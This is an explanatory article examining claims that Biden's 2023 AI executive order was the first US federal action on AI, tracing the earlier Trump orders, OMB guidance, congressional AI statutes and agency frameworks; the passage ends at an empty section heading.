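# Was Biden's 2023 executive order the first US federal action on AI?

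## What the claim says and what the 2023 order was

Executive Order 14110 instructed US federal agencies on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Many reports in the week of the signing called it the first US executive order on artificial intelligence (AI), or the first federal policy or regulation on the subject. Most versions of that claim are false, though some are closer to the truth than others. Trump had signed orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, Congress had passed several Acts on it, and some agencies already had binding rules.

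### What reporters wrote

On the day of the signing, Gizmodo ran the headline *Biden Issues Nation’s First AI Executive Order*. CNBC called the order "the U.S. government's first action of its kind", a line that Theara Coleman repeated in The Week's *Biden signs executive order to regulate generative AI*. That week, Isobel O'Sullivan stated unambiguously in Tech.co's *White House Gets “Aggressive” on AI With First Executive Order* that the government had "previously issued no official AI-focused executive order".

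The New York Times made a different claim shortly before the signing, when its reporters Sanger and Kang wrote that Biden would outline "the federal government's first regulations on artificial intelligence systems". They quoted an analyst from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which repeated the phrase on its own site in *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

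The claim also reached professionals who follow policy for work. Jones Day's *President Biden Issues Executive Order* (2023), written for the law firm's clients, described a "first-of-its-kind executive order". CFO Brew's *Sweeping AI executive order will serve as an early guardrail* (2023), published for finance executives on 1 November, called it "the US government's first executive order on artificial intelligence".

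These lines contain three separate claims:

1. No president had signed an executive order on AI before. Gizmodo, Tech.co and CFO Brew all wrote this.
2. The federal government had no law or policy on AI before. This is the broad reading of CNBC's "first action of its kind".
3. The federal government had never regulated AI before. This is what the Times reported.

Some wordings could fit more than one claim on the list. Martin Matishak and Suzanne Smalley, in The Record's *White House prepares broad AI order including security and safety rules*, wrote of the "first-ever binding government action on AI", which is a version of the second claim if they meant binding on agencies and the third if they meant binding on companies. The headline of The Daily Beast's *Biden Issues First Executive Order That Addresses AI Risks* has "first" but the text has "his first executive order", so a reader could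 take it to mean the first by any president or only Biden's first. The oddest case is IR Insider's *Biden’s Executive Order to Establish Regulations for Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2023), which calls the order "the first of its kind in the US" and in the next sentence names Executive Order 13960, Trump's 2020 order, as something it built on.

Other writers were more careful at the time. Caitlin Andrews of the International Association of Privacy Professionals called the order the government's "first comprehensive action" (Andrews, in *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI*). Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* called it the "farthest-reaching official policy", and The Markup's *The Problems Biden’s AI Order Must Address* (2023) described it as "America's first concerted attempt to control" the technology. "Comprehensive" and "concerted"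 are debatable, but neither word rules out earlier federal action. The scholarly survey *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) is also accurate. It describes a number of AI-related executive orders since 2016 and calls Biden's "the most comprehensive to date".

The error persisted after the order was revoked. Gizmodo updated its story on the afternoon of the signing to add details and expert comment, but the page carries no correction and the headline remains. On 21 January 2025, the day after the revocation, Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden’s AI Safety Law* (2025) described a "first ever executive order" on how people develop and use AI in the US. The same month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) made the rival claim that Trump had signed "the first-ever Executive Order on AI" in 2019.

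### Orders, statutes, regulations and guidance

Whether the 2023 order was the "first" depends on which kind of federal action is meant, and news reports tend to conflate different kinds.

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. It relies on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and any later president can cancel it by signing a new one. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents that includes a short account of US policy, he did so in a general rescission order signed on his first day back in office.

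A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind agencies, companies and private citizens, and a president cannot revoke it. Only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down.

A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a statute and that people and companies outside government must obey. An agency normally has to go through a new rulemaking to undo one, unless Congress or a court overturns it first.

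Guidance is an official statement of how agencies should act or how they read the law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, can use guidance to direct federal agencies. Guidance does not itself bind the public, and the office that issued it can usually withdraw it with little formal procedure.

Tech.co called the 2023 order a "bill" in one article and a "law" in the other, but it was neither. Sanger and Kang called everything in it "regulations," even the "recommendations, but not requirements" on watermarks for AI-generated images, though nonbinding recommendations are guidance at most.

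The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directs the Secretary of Commerce to "propose regulations" for cloud-computing companies (section 4.2(c)), so any regulation would come later and from the Commerce Department. It also directs OMB to "issue guidance" on how agencies use AI (section 10.1(b)). The order gives nobody a right to sue the government (section 13(c)). Its definition of "agency" (section 3(a)) excludes the independent regulators, among them the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, so Biden could only "encourage" those bodies to act.

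### What the order contained

Harris and Jaikaran (2024) inventoried the order in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares briefings for members of Congress. They found that Biden had directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, which they sorted into eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the federal government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Their tallies add up to 111 requirements. The largest group, 29, concerns the government's own use of AI, including hiring people who understand the technology. Safety and security is second with 27, and support for workers has only four.

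Most of the order gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should handle AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The Labor Department had a year to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. Other sections dealt with visas for AI specialists, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, labels for AI-generated content and a new White House council to coordinate the work. The provision that drew the most attention required developers of the most powerful models to report on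 their training and safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents place demands on companies for national defence.

### The earlier measures in its own text

The order itself contains evidence against the broad claim, because it repeatedly refers to federal law and policy on AI that already existed.

The 2023 order takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from an earlier federal AI statute. Section 3(b) gives the term the meaning "set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)", which is the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That act became law on 1 January 2021, nearly three years before the order.

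Section 2(d) lists "important steps that have already been taken". The first is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House paper from October 2022. The second is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. The third is a February 2023 executive order on racial equity, which the White House counted among its measures against algorithmic discrimination.

The references that most undermine the claim are in section 10.1, which covers the government's own use of AI. Biden required agencies to appoint Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers, whose duties included those in section 8(c) of Trump's 2020 order, Executive Order 13960. Biden's order cites the earlier one by its full title, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". Section 10.1(e) also directs OMB to "update or replace" guidance that the 2020 order had established.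 Sections 10.1(d) and (e) cite a 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act, on agencies' AI contracts and their published lists of AI uses.

The 2023 order was not the first executive order on AI, because it assigns duties from an earlier one. The statutes also disprove the second claim. These passages don't disprove the third claim, since none of them shows an earlier federal rule that imposed requirements on AI companies.

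The 2023 order does not mention Executive Order 13859, which Trump signed on 11 February 2019 to launch the American AI Initiative. A reader who relied on the 2023 order alone would trace presidential orders on AI back only to December 2020.

### What the White House said that day

Nobody in the administration seems to have called the order the first of anything. The White House fact sheet announcing it, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls the order "landmark" and its measures "the most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from the risks of AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff whom nearly every outlet quoted, called them "the strongest set of actions any government in the world has ever taken". At the ceremony, according to the transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden called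 the order the "most significant action" any government had ever taken on AI safety and security. He used the words "first-ever" in that speech, but about a code of conduct that the G7 countries had just agreed to. Vice President Kamala Harris, who introduced him, did not describe the order as a first either.

These boasts are about the order's size, so they are compatible with earlier, smaller orders, but they are easy to misremember as claims that it came first. CFO Brew uses the phrase "first executive order" in its opening sentence and quotes Reed's "strongest set of actions" in the next paragraph. Biden's speech may also have contributed to the "first regulation" version of the claim. He said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them, but the order's text requires them to report to the government and doesn't mention waiting for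 approval.

The administration's omissions probably mattered more. The fact sheet presents the order as building on "previous actions the President has taken", and every earlier step it lists is Biden's: voluntary promises from 15 companies, the Blueprint, the racial equity order, and a cybersecurity contest. Biden and Harris also kept to their own record in their speeches. CRS had no such political motive, but its summary, published five months later, has some of the same gaps.

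| Earlier measure | Text of the 2023 order | Fact sheet | CRS summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | No | No | No |
| 2020 order | Yes | No | No |
| Initiative Act | Yes, by its place in the US Code | No | No |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | No | No | Yes |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Yes | No | Yes |
| NIST framework (2023) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blueprint (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

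The fact sheet mattered more because it came out before the order's text. Sanger and Kang noted that the administration had not released the text as of the Sunday before the signing, and Andrews also noted that the fact sheet came first. The Record quoted the fact sheet in a story published before Biden signed the order. Journalists working without the text had a document full of superlatives that did not mention Trump, the 2020 order or any Act of Congress on AI. Some of them may well have concluded that there was nothing earlier to mention.

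That is a plausible origin for the error, but nobody has shown that it was the actual one, and it cannot explain every case. Gizmodo had a copy of the order by that afternoon and quoted the sentence in section 2(d) directly after the one that lists the earlier steps. Its staff may not have read as far as the 2020 order, which first appears on page 30 of 39 in the official printing. The writer at IR Insider knew of the 2020 order but still called Biden's the first of its kind. When Tech.co repeated the claim in January 2025, the full text had been public for more than fourteen months.

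## The first executive order on AI: the orders of 2019 and 2020

Biden was not the first president to sign an executive order on AI. Trump signed one on 11 February 2019 and another on 3 December 2020. Both have "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published each within a week. The only way to dispute this is to argue that the orders were not really about AI, which depends on what they contain.

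### The 2019 order

The 2019 order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), starts from the premise that the United States leads the world in AI and should stay there. Trump set out five principles: achieve technical breakthroughs, develop standards and remove barriers to deployment, train workers, protect civil liberties and public trust, and open foreign markets while keeping critical technology from rivals. He also gave agencies six objectives, which largely overlap with the principles but are more practical. They include opening federal data and computing to researchers, and writing technical standards that make AI systems harder to attack.

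Section 4 directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and to report each year which programs this affected and what they would spend. It set no dollar figure. Each agency was to budget "an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate", and a president can't appropriate money by executive order. Section 5 was more specific. It gave OMB 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets and models needed better access or quality, and it required six agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and NASA, to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers. Section 7 steered existing fellowships and training programs towards AI, with a preference for American citizens. Section 8 called for a plan, which officials could classify, to protect the US advantage in AI.

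The order covers regulation as well as research and competitiveness. Its section 6 is headed "Guidance for Regulation of AI Applications".

### What OMB told the regulators

Section 6 gave OMB 180 days to send all agencies a memorandum on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI, after publishing a draft for comment. Agencies with regulatory powers then had 180 days to review those powers and send OMB a plan for following the memorandum. NIST had 180 days to write a plan for federal work on technical standards, and it finished a day early.

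OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), to agencies on 17 November 2020, more than a year late. It covers AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government" and expressly excludes the government's own use.

Vought mostly asked for restraint. He told regulators to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". They were to compare the risks of using an AI system with the risks of doing without it, so a flawed system could still be acceptable if it was safer than existing practice. He discouraged rules that fix a product's technical design, arguing that advances in the technology would soon make them obsolete. He suggested alternatives such as voluntary standards and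 pilot programs in which an agency waives its normal rules. He also noted that agencies could sometimes use their authority against burdensome or inconsistent state laws.

The memorandum isn't purely deregulatory, though. Its ten principles include fairness, disclosure, and safety and security, under which regulators should consider whether an AI application produces unlawful discrimination, whether people need to know they are dealing with AI, and how an attacker might exploit the system. A technical appendix warns that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which is close to how AI safety researchers describe their central problem.

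At the time, FedScoop's *‘Avoid a precautionary approach’ when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* described the document as White House guidance on how to regulate AI applications made for the US market.

Regulators' plans were due on 17 May 2021, but few replied. Eighteen months later, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five, from the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development. Energy had written "None" in every section, and its web page, *M-21-06* (2021), states that the department "has no information in response". The health department, by contrast, identified 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI applications and listed four planned regulatory actions. The Transportation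 Department, which oversees the safety of aircraft and cars, posted no plan.

The figure of 41 is an estimate. A White House committee chose which agencies had the duty, and when Lawrence and colleagues asked which it had chosen, they got no answer.

### The 2020 order

Trump's second order, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), concerns AI that civilian agencies use themselves. It contains nine principles to which agencies "shall adhere". Their use of AI has to be:

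- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable, with clear human roles
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

Section 5 gave a council of the government's chief information officers 60 days to set a format for listing AI uses. Each agency then had 180 days to list its current and planned uses, except classified and sensitive ones, and had to repeat the exercise every year. Agencies had to share each list with other agencies within 60 days of completing it and publish it within 120 days.

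Agencies also had to check the systems on the list against the order. For any system that did not comply, they had 120 days to write a plan to fix or retire it. They only had to "strive" to carry out the plans within a further 180 days, using only the resources they already had.

The order has large exclusions. It does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, or national security systems elsewhere in government. Trump pointed instead to ethical principles that the Defense Department and the intelligence community had adopted earlier in 2020. The order also exempts independent regulators, research, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. It borrows its definition of AI from a 2018 defense act.

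### Whether these orders were "about AI"

The best defence of the claim is that Biden's order was the first on AI in the sense that people cared about in 2023, because Biden set out to control AI's dangers, while Trump's orders promoted AI or told agencies how to use it. This defence has some merit, since neither Trump order placed a duty on any company. Vought's memorandum also focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do specific tasks, whereas the best-known provision of the 2023 order was about the most powerful general models.

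Most of the 2023 order consisted of instructions to agencies, and about a quarter of its requirements covered the government's own use of AI, which is the whole subject of the 2020 order. Disqualifying the 2020 order because it governed only agencies would mean disqualifying that quarter of Biden's order too, so this objection doesn't make his the first executive order on AI.

Trump's orders did more than promote AI. Section 6 of the 2019 order set in motion a policy on regulating private AI. The policy was to regulate lightly, which some may consider far too timid, but it was still a policy on AI. The 2020 order has "Promoting" in its title, but it also places many constraints on agencies. They "shall ensure the safety, security, and resiliency of their AI applications", "shall ensure" that they regularly test those applications against the order's principles, and must retire systems that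 fail.

Section 9(a) of the 2019 order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes and data sets. Taken literally, this would make the order about federal spending, which would help the case that Biden's order was the first on AI, but the wording is probably just bad drafting. The definition is circular and doesn't fit the rest of the order, which also covers workers' skills and the civil liberties of people affected by AI. OMB, the office responsible for carrying out section 6, read "AI" in the ordinary way. Vought's memorandum under that section took its definition from the 2018 defence act, which covers systems that learn from data or do tasks that need human-like perception or planning.

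The only valid point in the defence is that Trump imposed no requirements on companies. That is relevant to the claim about regulation, but not to which executive order came first.

### How far agencies carried them out

People may have forgotten the orders because they had so few visible results. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) first published Lawrence, Cui and Ho's findings in a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*, on 20 December 2022, ten months before Biden signed his order. They divided the two orders and the AI in Government Act, a 2020 statute, into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that officials had met each one. They searched for AI inventories from 220 agencies at the web address that official guidance suggested, through a general web search, on each agency's own site, and in the government's AI library.

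They could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. The breakdown in the 2023 version of the study is worse than that figure suggests: about 27% were implemented, 16% were not, and 58% could not be determined. The summary table in that version swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings, so it is safer to rely on the text. Of the agencies that were probably required to send OMB a regulatory plan, 88% had not published one.

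The share of agencies without an inventory depends on how agencies are grouped. Of all 220 agencies, 76% had neither their own inventory nor entries in a parent department's. The share was 57% among 37 large parent agencies, and the lowest in any grouping was 47%, hence the summary "roughly half or more".

These numbers cover only public evidence, so they miss anything agencies did without announcing it. The orders were also vague about who had to comply. An agency with no AI could not tell whether it had to say so publicly, and some of the 76% may have had nothing to list. But Lawrence and colleagues gave agencies the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous requirements, and some failures were clear. The housing department's inventory listed no AI uses, although an earlier survey of federal agencies had found at least one there.

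Compliance has improved since. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in the inventories by December 2023, though it also found gaps and errors that led it to make 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, still cites the older figure of under 40% without a date, and a reader could easily take it as current.

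Weak execution plausibly explains why reporters in 2023 had forgotten the orders, since an instruction that half the government ignores doesn't generate much news. Lawrence and colleagues still treat both orders as binding law, which is why they could count the failures to carry them out.

### The White House's rival claim

Trump's staff have also claimed firsts for him. Besides its claim about the 2019 order, the White House fact sheet of 23 January 2025 credits him with "the world's first AI regulatory guidance to govern AI development in the private sector". In July, the White House repeated both claims in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025).

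The 2019 order appears to be the first executive order on AI. An earlier order may well have mentioned AI in passing, but nobody seems to have found one devoted to it.

"World's first AI regulatory guidance" must refer to Vought's memorandum, M-21-06, but the fact sheet overstates what it did. The memorandum advised regulators and bound no company, so "govern" is the wrong word. "World's first" is also doubtful, because Singapore published a governance framework for companies that use AI in January 2019, before Trump had signed even the 2019 order. Vought told agencies to consider "existing international frameworks to which the United States has committed itself", and the US had endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in May 2019. It might be true that no government had previously told all its regulators how to approach private AI in general, but the White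 House offered no evidence for this much narrower claim.

The fact sheet's third claim is that Trump's 2020 action was the "first-ever guidance for Federal agency adoption of AI". The 2020 order itself weakens this claim, because it cites principles that the Defense Department had adopted that February. It would be easier to defend the claim that the guidance was the first for civilian agencies across the government. The fact sheet also makes a simpler mistake. It says the order Trump signed that day revoked Biden's, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order three days earlier.

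### Whether they are still in force

Both of Trump's orders outlasted Biden's 2023 order. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) draws on the 2019 order, the 2020 order and M-21-06 in its survey of agencies' current AI requirements. It lists the 2023 order as rescinded but does not list either of Trump's that way.

OMB relies heavily on the 2020 order. In April 2025 Vought, who was director again, issued memorandum M-25-21 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires agencies to keep their AI trustworthy "in accordance with Executive Order 13960". The memorandum is stricter than the 2020 order, which let agencies choose between fixing and retiring a system. It gave them a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions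 that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and they must stop using any that don't comply. It also covers the independent regulators that the 2020 order had exempted. For rules on private AI, a footnote refers agencies to M-21-06. The memorandum mistakenly cites section 6 of the 2020 order for the nine principles, which are in section 3.

Agencies must also still publish the annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the 2020 order as one of three sources of this requirement, alongside a 2022 statute and M-25-21, and set a publication deadline of 28 January 2026. The statute would require agencies to continue the inventory even if a president revoked the order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces both the inventories and the risk-based principles in current policy to Trump's first-term orders.

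Both orders are therefore very probably still in force in December 2026. However, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and anyone who needs certainty about the older orders can check whether it amended them.

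## The first federal law or policy on AI: Congress, the 2022 Blueprint and the years before 2019

Congress had passed several AI laws before Biden signed his executive order in October 2023. These laws are the best evidence against the broad version of the claim, that the United States had no federal law or policy on AI before then. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a CRS report published twelve weeks before the order, lists several of them. Harris counted at least 75 bills on AI or with AI provisions introduced in 2021 and 2022 alone, six of which became law.

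*Regulating AI* (2026), a paper on state policy, still makes this mistake. It describes other governments' initiatives to regulate AI and says the US joined them with Biden's order in 2023. "Initiatives to regulate" is narrower than "law or policy", but even by that standard the paper omits the memorandum on regulating private AI that OMB sent to agencies in 2020.

Four statutes matter most here:

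| Statute | Became law | Signed by | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 | August 2018 | Trump | The Defense Department's AI work |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | December 2020 | Trump | AI in civilian agencies |
| Initiative Act | January 2021 | Nobody | Research, standards and coordination |
| Advancing American AI Act | December 2022 | Biden | Agencies' AI contracts and inventories |

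### What is in the Initiative Act

Harris calls the Initiative Act "arguably the most expansive" of these laws. Congress passed it as one division of the defence act for fiscal 2021, and most of its text is now in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

Section 9401 defines AI as a "machine-based system" that works towards goals people have set, and whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a real or virtual environment. The system has to perceive an environment, turn what it perceives into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to produce options for information or action. Congress took most of this definition from the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The definition covers film recommenders as well as chatbots, and Biden reused it in his 2023 executive order.

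Section 9411 requires the president to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative with four purposes: keep the US ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce for AI, and coordinate research between civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services.

Section 9412 puts a coordinating office inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office mostly supports the Initiative's committees, answers inquiries and does public outreach. Section 9413 assigns the planning to a committee of agency officials, who had until January 2023 to write a strategic plan for federal AI research, with goals and metrics, and must update it at least every three years. The plan must cover long-term funding, datasets, computing, training, and research on ethics, safety, security and bias. The officials also propose a joint budget each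 year and report on spending to fifteen committees of Congress.

Section 9414 requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a committee of outside experts to advise the president on thirteen topics. One is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Congress passed this nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. The experts also advise on whether to oversee AI through regulation or by other means, and on who is responsible when an AI system breaks an existing law. A subcommittee covers police use of AI, including facial recognition. These are some of the issues that made the 2023 order famous, although the committee can only give advice.

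Section 9431 has the National Science Foundation fund a network of AI research institutes. Each works on a sector, such as health or agriculture, or on a problem common to many, such as trustworthiness. Awards last five years, can be renewed, and go only to institutes in the US. Section 9415 set up a task force of twelve people, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, to plan a shared computing pool called the National AI Research Resource. The task force delivered its final plan in January 2023. *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (2024) lists a pilot of this resource among the tasks in Biden's order, so one of the order's better-known projects began in Congress.

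The Act also covers some AI safety. It requires the Energy Department to fund research on trustworthy AI, and under that heading it lists "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control".

Congress authorised about $6.3 billion for all this over fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The National Science Foundation's share was $4.8 billion, the Energy Department's $1.15 billion and NIST's $391 million. The weather and oceans agency, NOAA, got $10 million for an AI centre. Authorising money only permits later spending, and Congress has to appropriate it separately. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, confuses the two when it writes that Congress had "appropriated $400 million to NIST". The chapter's last section, which funds research on veterans' health, does not belong in the total because it comes from a different statute, the Energy Act of 2020, and was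 placed in the chapter by the editors of the code.

The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031. That limit applies to "the Initiative", so the definition of AI and NIST's separate duties will probably remain in force after that date.

None of these provisions puts a duty on AI companies. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies the *National AI Initiative Act* as applying primarily to government, so the Act is not evidence that anyone had regulated AI companies.

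### The law Trump vetoed

No president signed the Initiative Act, though people who know about it often think Trump did. AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, for example, has the entry "Signed: January 1, 2021".

Trump vetoed the whole defence bill on 23 December 2020. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him on 28 December. The Senate followed on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). Both votes easily passed the required two-thirds of those voting. It was the first time Congress had overridden a Trump veto, according to Defense One's *Senate Joins House in Overriding Trump’s NDAA Veto* (2021).

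The veto was unrelated to AI, which Trump did not mention in his message to the House, printed in the Congressional Record (2020). He complained that the bill did not repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. He also objected to renaming military bases, to limits on troop withdrawals and on his use of construction money, and to a provision that he thought would slow the rollout of 5G.

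Trump's staff welcomed the AI provisions. In January 2021, in the last weeks of his term, the White House announced that it had set up the new coordinating office. It said the Act had "codified into law and expanded" the administration's existing work, including five lines of effort from the 2019 order, but did not mention the veto. The claim of continuity is fair, and Harris also describes the Act as codifying the American AI Initiative. Trump did not sign the Act, but his veto does not prove that he opposed it.

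How it passed may help explain why so few reporters remembered it in 2023. The AI division was a small part of a $740 billion bill. Before the Senate's final vote, the two senators managing the bill, Jim Inhofe and Jack Reed, talked about cyberattacks, China and the troops, but not AI.

### The other statutes

Trump signed the earliest law in the table, the defence act for fiscal 2019, six months before the 2019 order. Section 238 of the act required the Defense Department to coordinate its AI work and put a senior official in charge of it. Harris says the act contains the first definition of AI in a federal statute.

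He also signed the AI in Government Act, part of a spending package, four days after vetoing the defence bill. Congress required OMB to advise agencies on removing barriers to AI and on finding and reducing discriminatory effects. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had to run a centre to help agencies adopt AI. The government's personnel office had to create or update a job category for AI work and estimate how many AI workers each agency would need.

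The Advancing American AI Act, which Biden signed ten months before his 2023 order, went further on some of the same subjects. It required OMB to ensure that contracts for AI protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and to pilot four new uses of AI. It also required every agency head outside the Defense Department to keep an inventory of AI uses, which until then only the 2020 order had required.

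OMB was also acting on these two laws when it issued its March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, one of the main products of Biden's order. Harris and Jaikaran describe the memorandum as consistent with both.

Congress had also legislated on AI fakes. The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, which became law in December 2020, directed NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on the technique behind many early deepfakes, and on standards for building tools to detect deepfakes.

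### Was the Blueprint federal policy?

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is harder to classify. It is the weakest evidence against the claim that Biden's 2023 order was the first federal action on AI, though it is the obvious document to cite.

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) summarises its five protections. People should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems and from algorithmic discrimination. They should have control over their data, know when an automated system is making decisions about them, and be able to opt out and reach a human where appropriate.

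The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* describes the Blueprint as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint does not change or interpret any statute or regulation, and neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it.

The Blueprint shows that the federal government was active on AI in 2022, but it is weak evidence that the government had a policy, because the office that published it plainly said it was not one. There is still a reasonable argument for calling it a policy. Lawyers write disclaimers to prevent lawsuits, and a disclaimer can't settle what a document is. The White House presented the Blueprint as part of Biden's agenda, and a year later he put it first among the steps his order built on. In everyday speech, a published statement of what an administration wants is a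 policy.

The documents published with it are better evidence. In the fact sheet, the White House listed guidance from May 2022 on how disability law applies to hiring algorithms, and AI ethics principles already in use at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also took credit for agencies' published inventories of AI uses, without naming the 2020 order that required them. It ended by stating that "U.S. law and policy already provides a range of protections" and recommended the Blueprint for filling the gaps. OSTP did name the 2020 order, Trump's Executive Order 13960, in its disclaimer, as an example of "existing policies and safeguards that govern automated systems". A year before the 2023 order, Biden's White House had therefore acknowledged in writing that a federal AI policy signed by Trump already existed.

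### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint are both voluntary, but Congress called for only the framework. The Initiative Act gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". NIST released it on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline and less than four months after the Blueprint.

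Congress also specified that the framework should include methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, along with case studies and common definitions of terms such as explainability, robustness and bias. NIST may not use the framework to require any particular product. The finished version sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

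Nobody outside government has to follow the framework, so it isn't regulation. Even federal agencies have no general duty to use it, which is why Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in May 2026, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). But the framework is good evidence of earlier federal policy, because Congress had decided by statute that the government should deal with AI risk by writing voluntary standards. The statute also requires NIST to keep those standards up to date. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that the framework remains in effect and that its status does not depend on changes to executive orders.

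### Before 2019

Federal action on AI also predates Trump's 2019 order, which some people name as the first when they correct the claim about Biden's 2023 order. President Obama's White House published a national AI research plan in October 2016, together with a report on AI policy, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's White House encouraged the view that its order came first. Its January 2021 announcement credits the administration with "the first ever national AI strategy", but also mentions a White House committee on AI that dates from 2018 and regular updates to the 2016 plan, starting in 2019. A research plan is arguably not a national strategy, but research was also a large part of the 2019 order.

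The military started even earlier. Harris puts the Defense Department's unclassified investment in AI at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016. In November 2012 the department had issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive was binding within the military, but it covered autonomous weapons, not all of which use AI. In the 1960s the department's research agency, ARPA, was already funding much of the work at the first AI laboratories, including those at MIT and Stanford.

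Trump signed the first executive order on AI in 2019, but no sensible definition of "federal action" makes that order the first. Section 238 is an earlier statute, and the 2016 plan and the 2012 directive are earlier policy documents. Calling the 2019 order the first federal action overlooks them, which is the same mistake as calling Biden's order the first. A research grant from the 1960s is earlier still, but reporters in 2023 did not have that in mind, and a definition that includes it is too loose to be much use.

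## The first regulation of AI companies: earlier binding rules and what the 2023 order added

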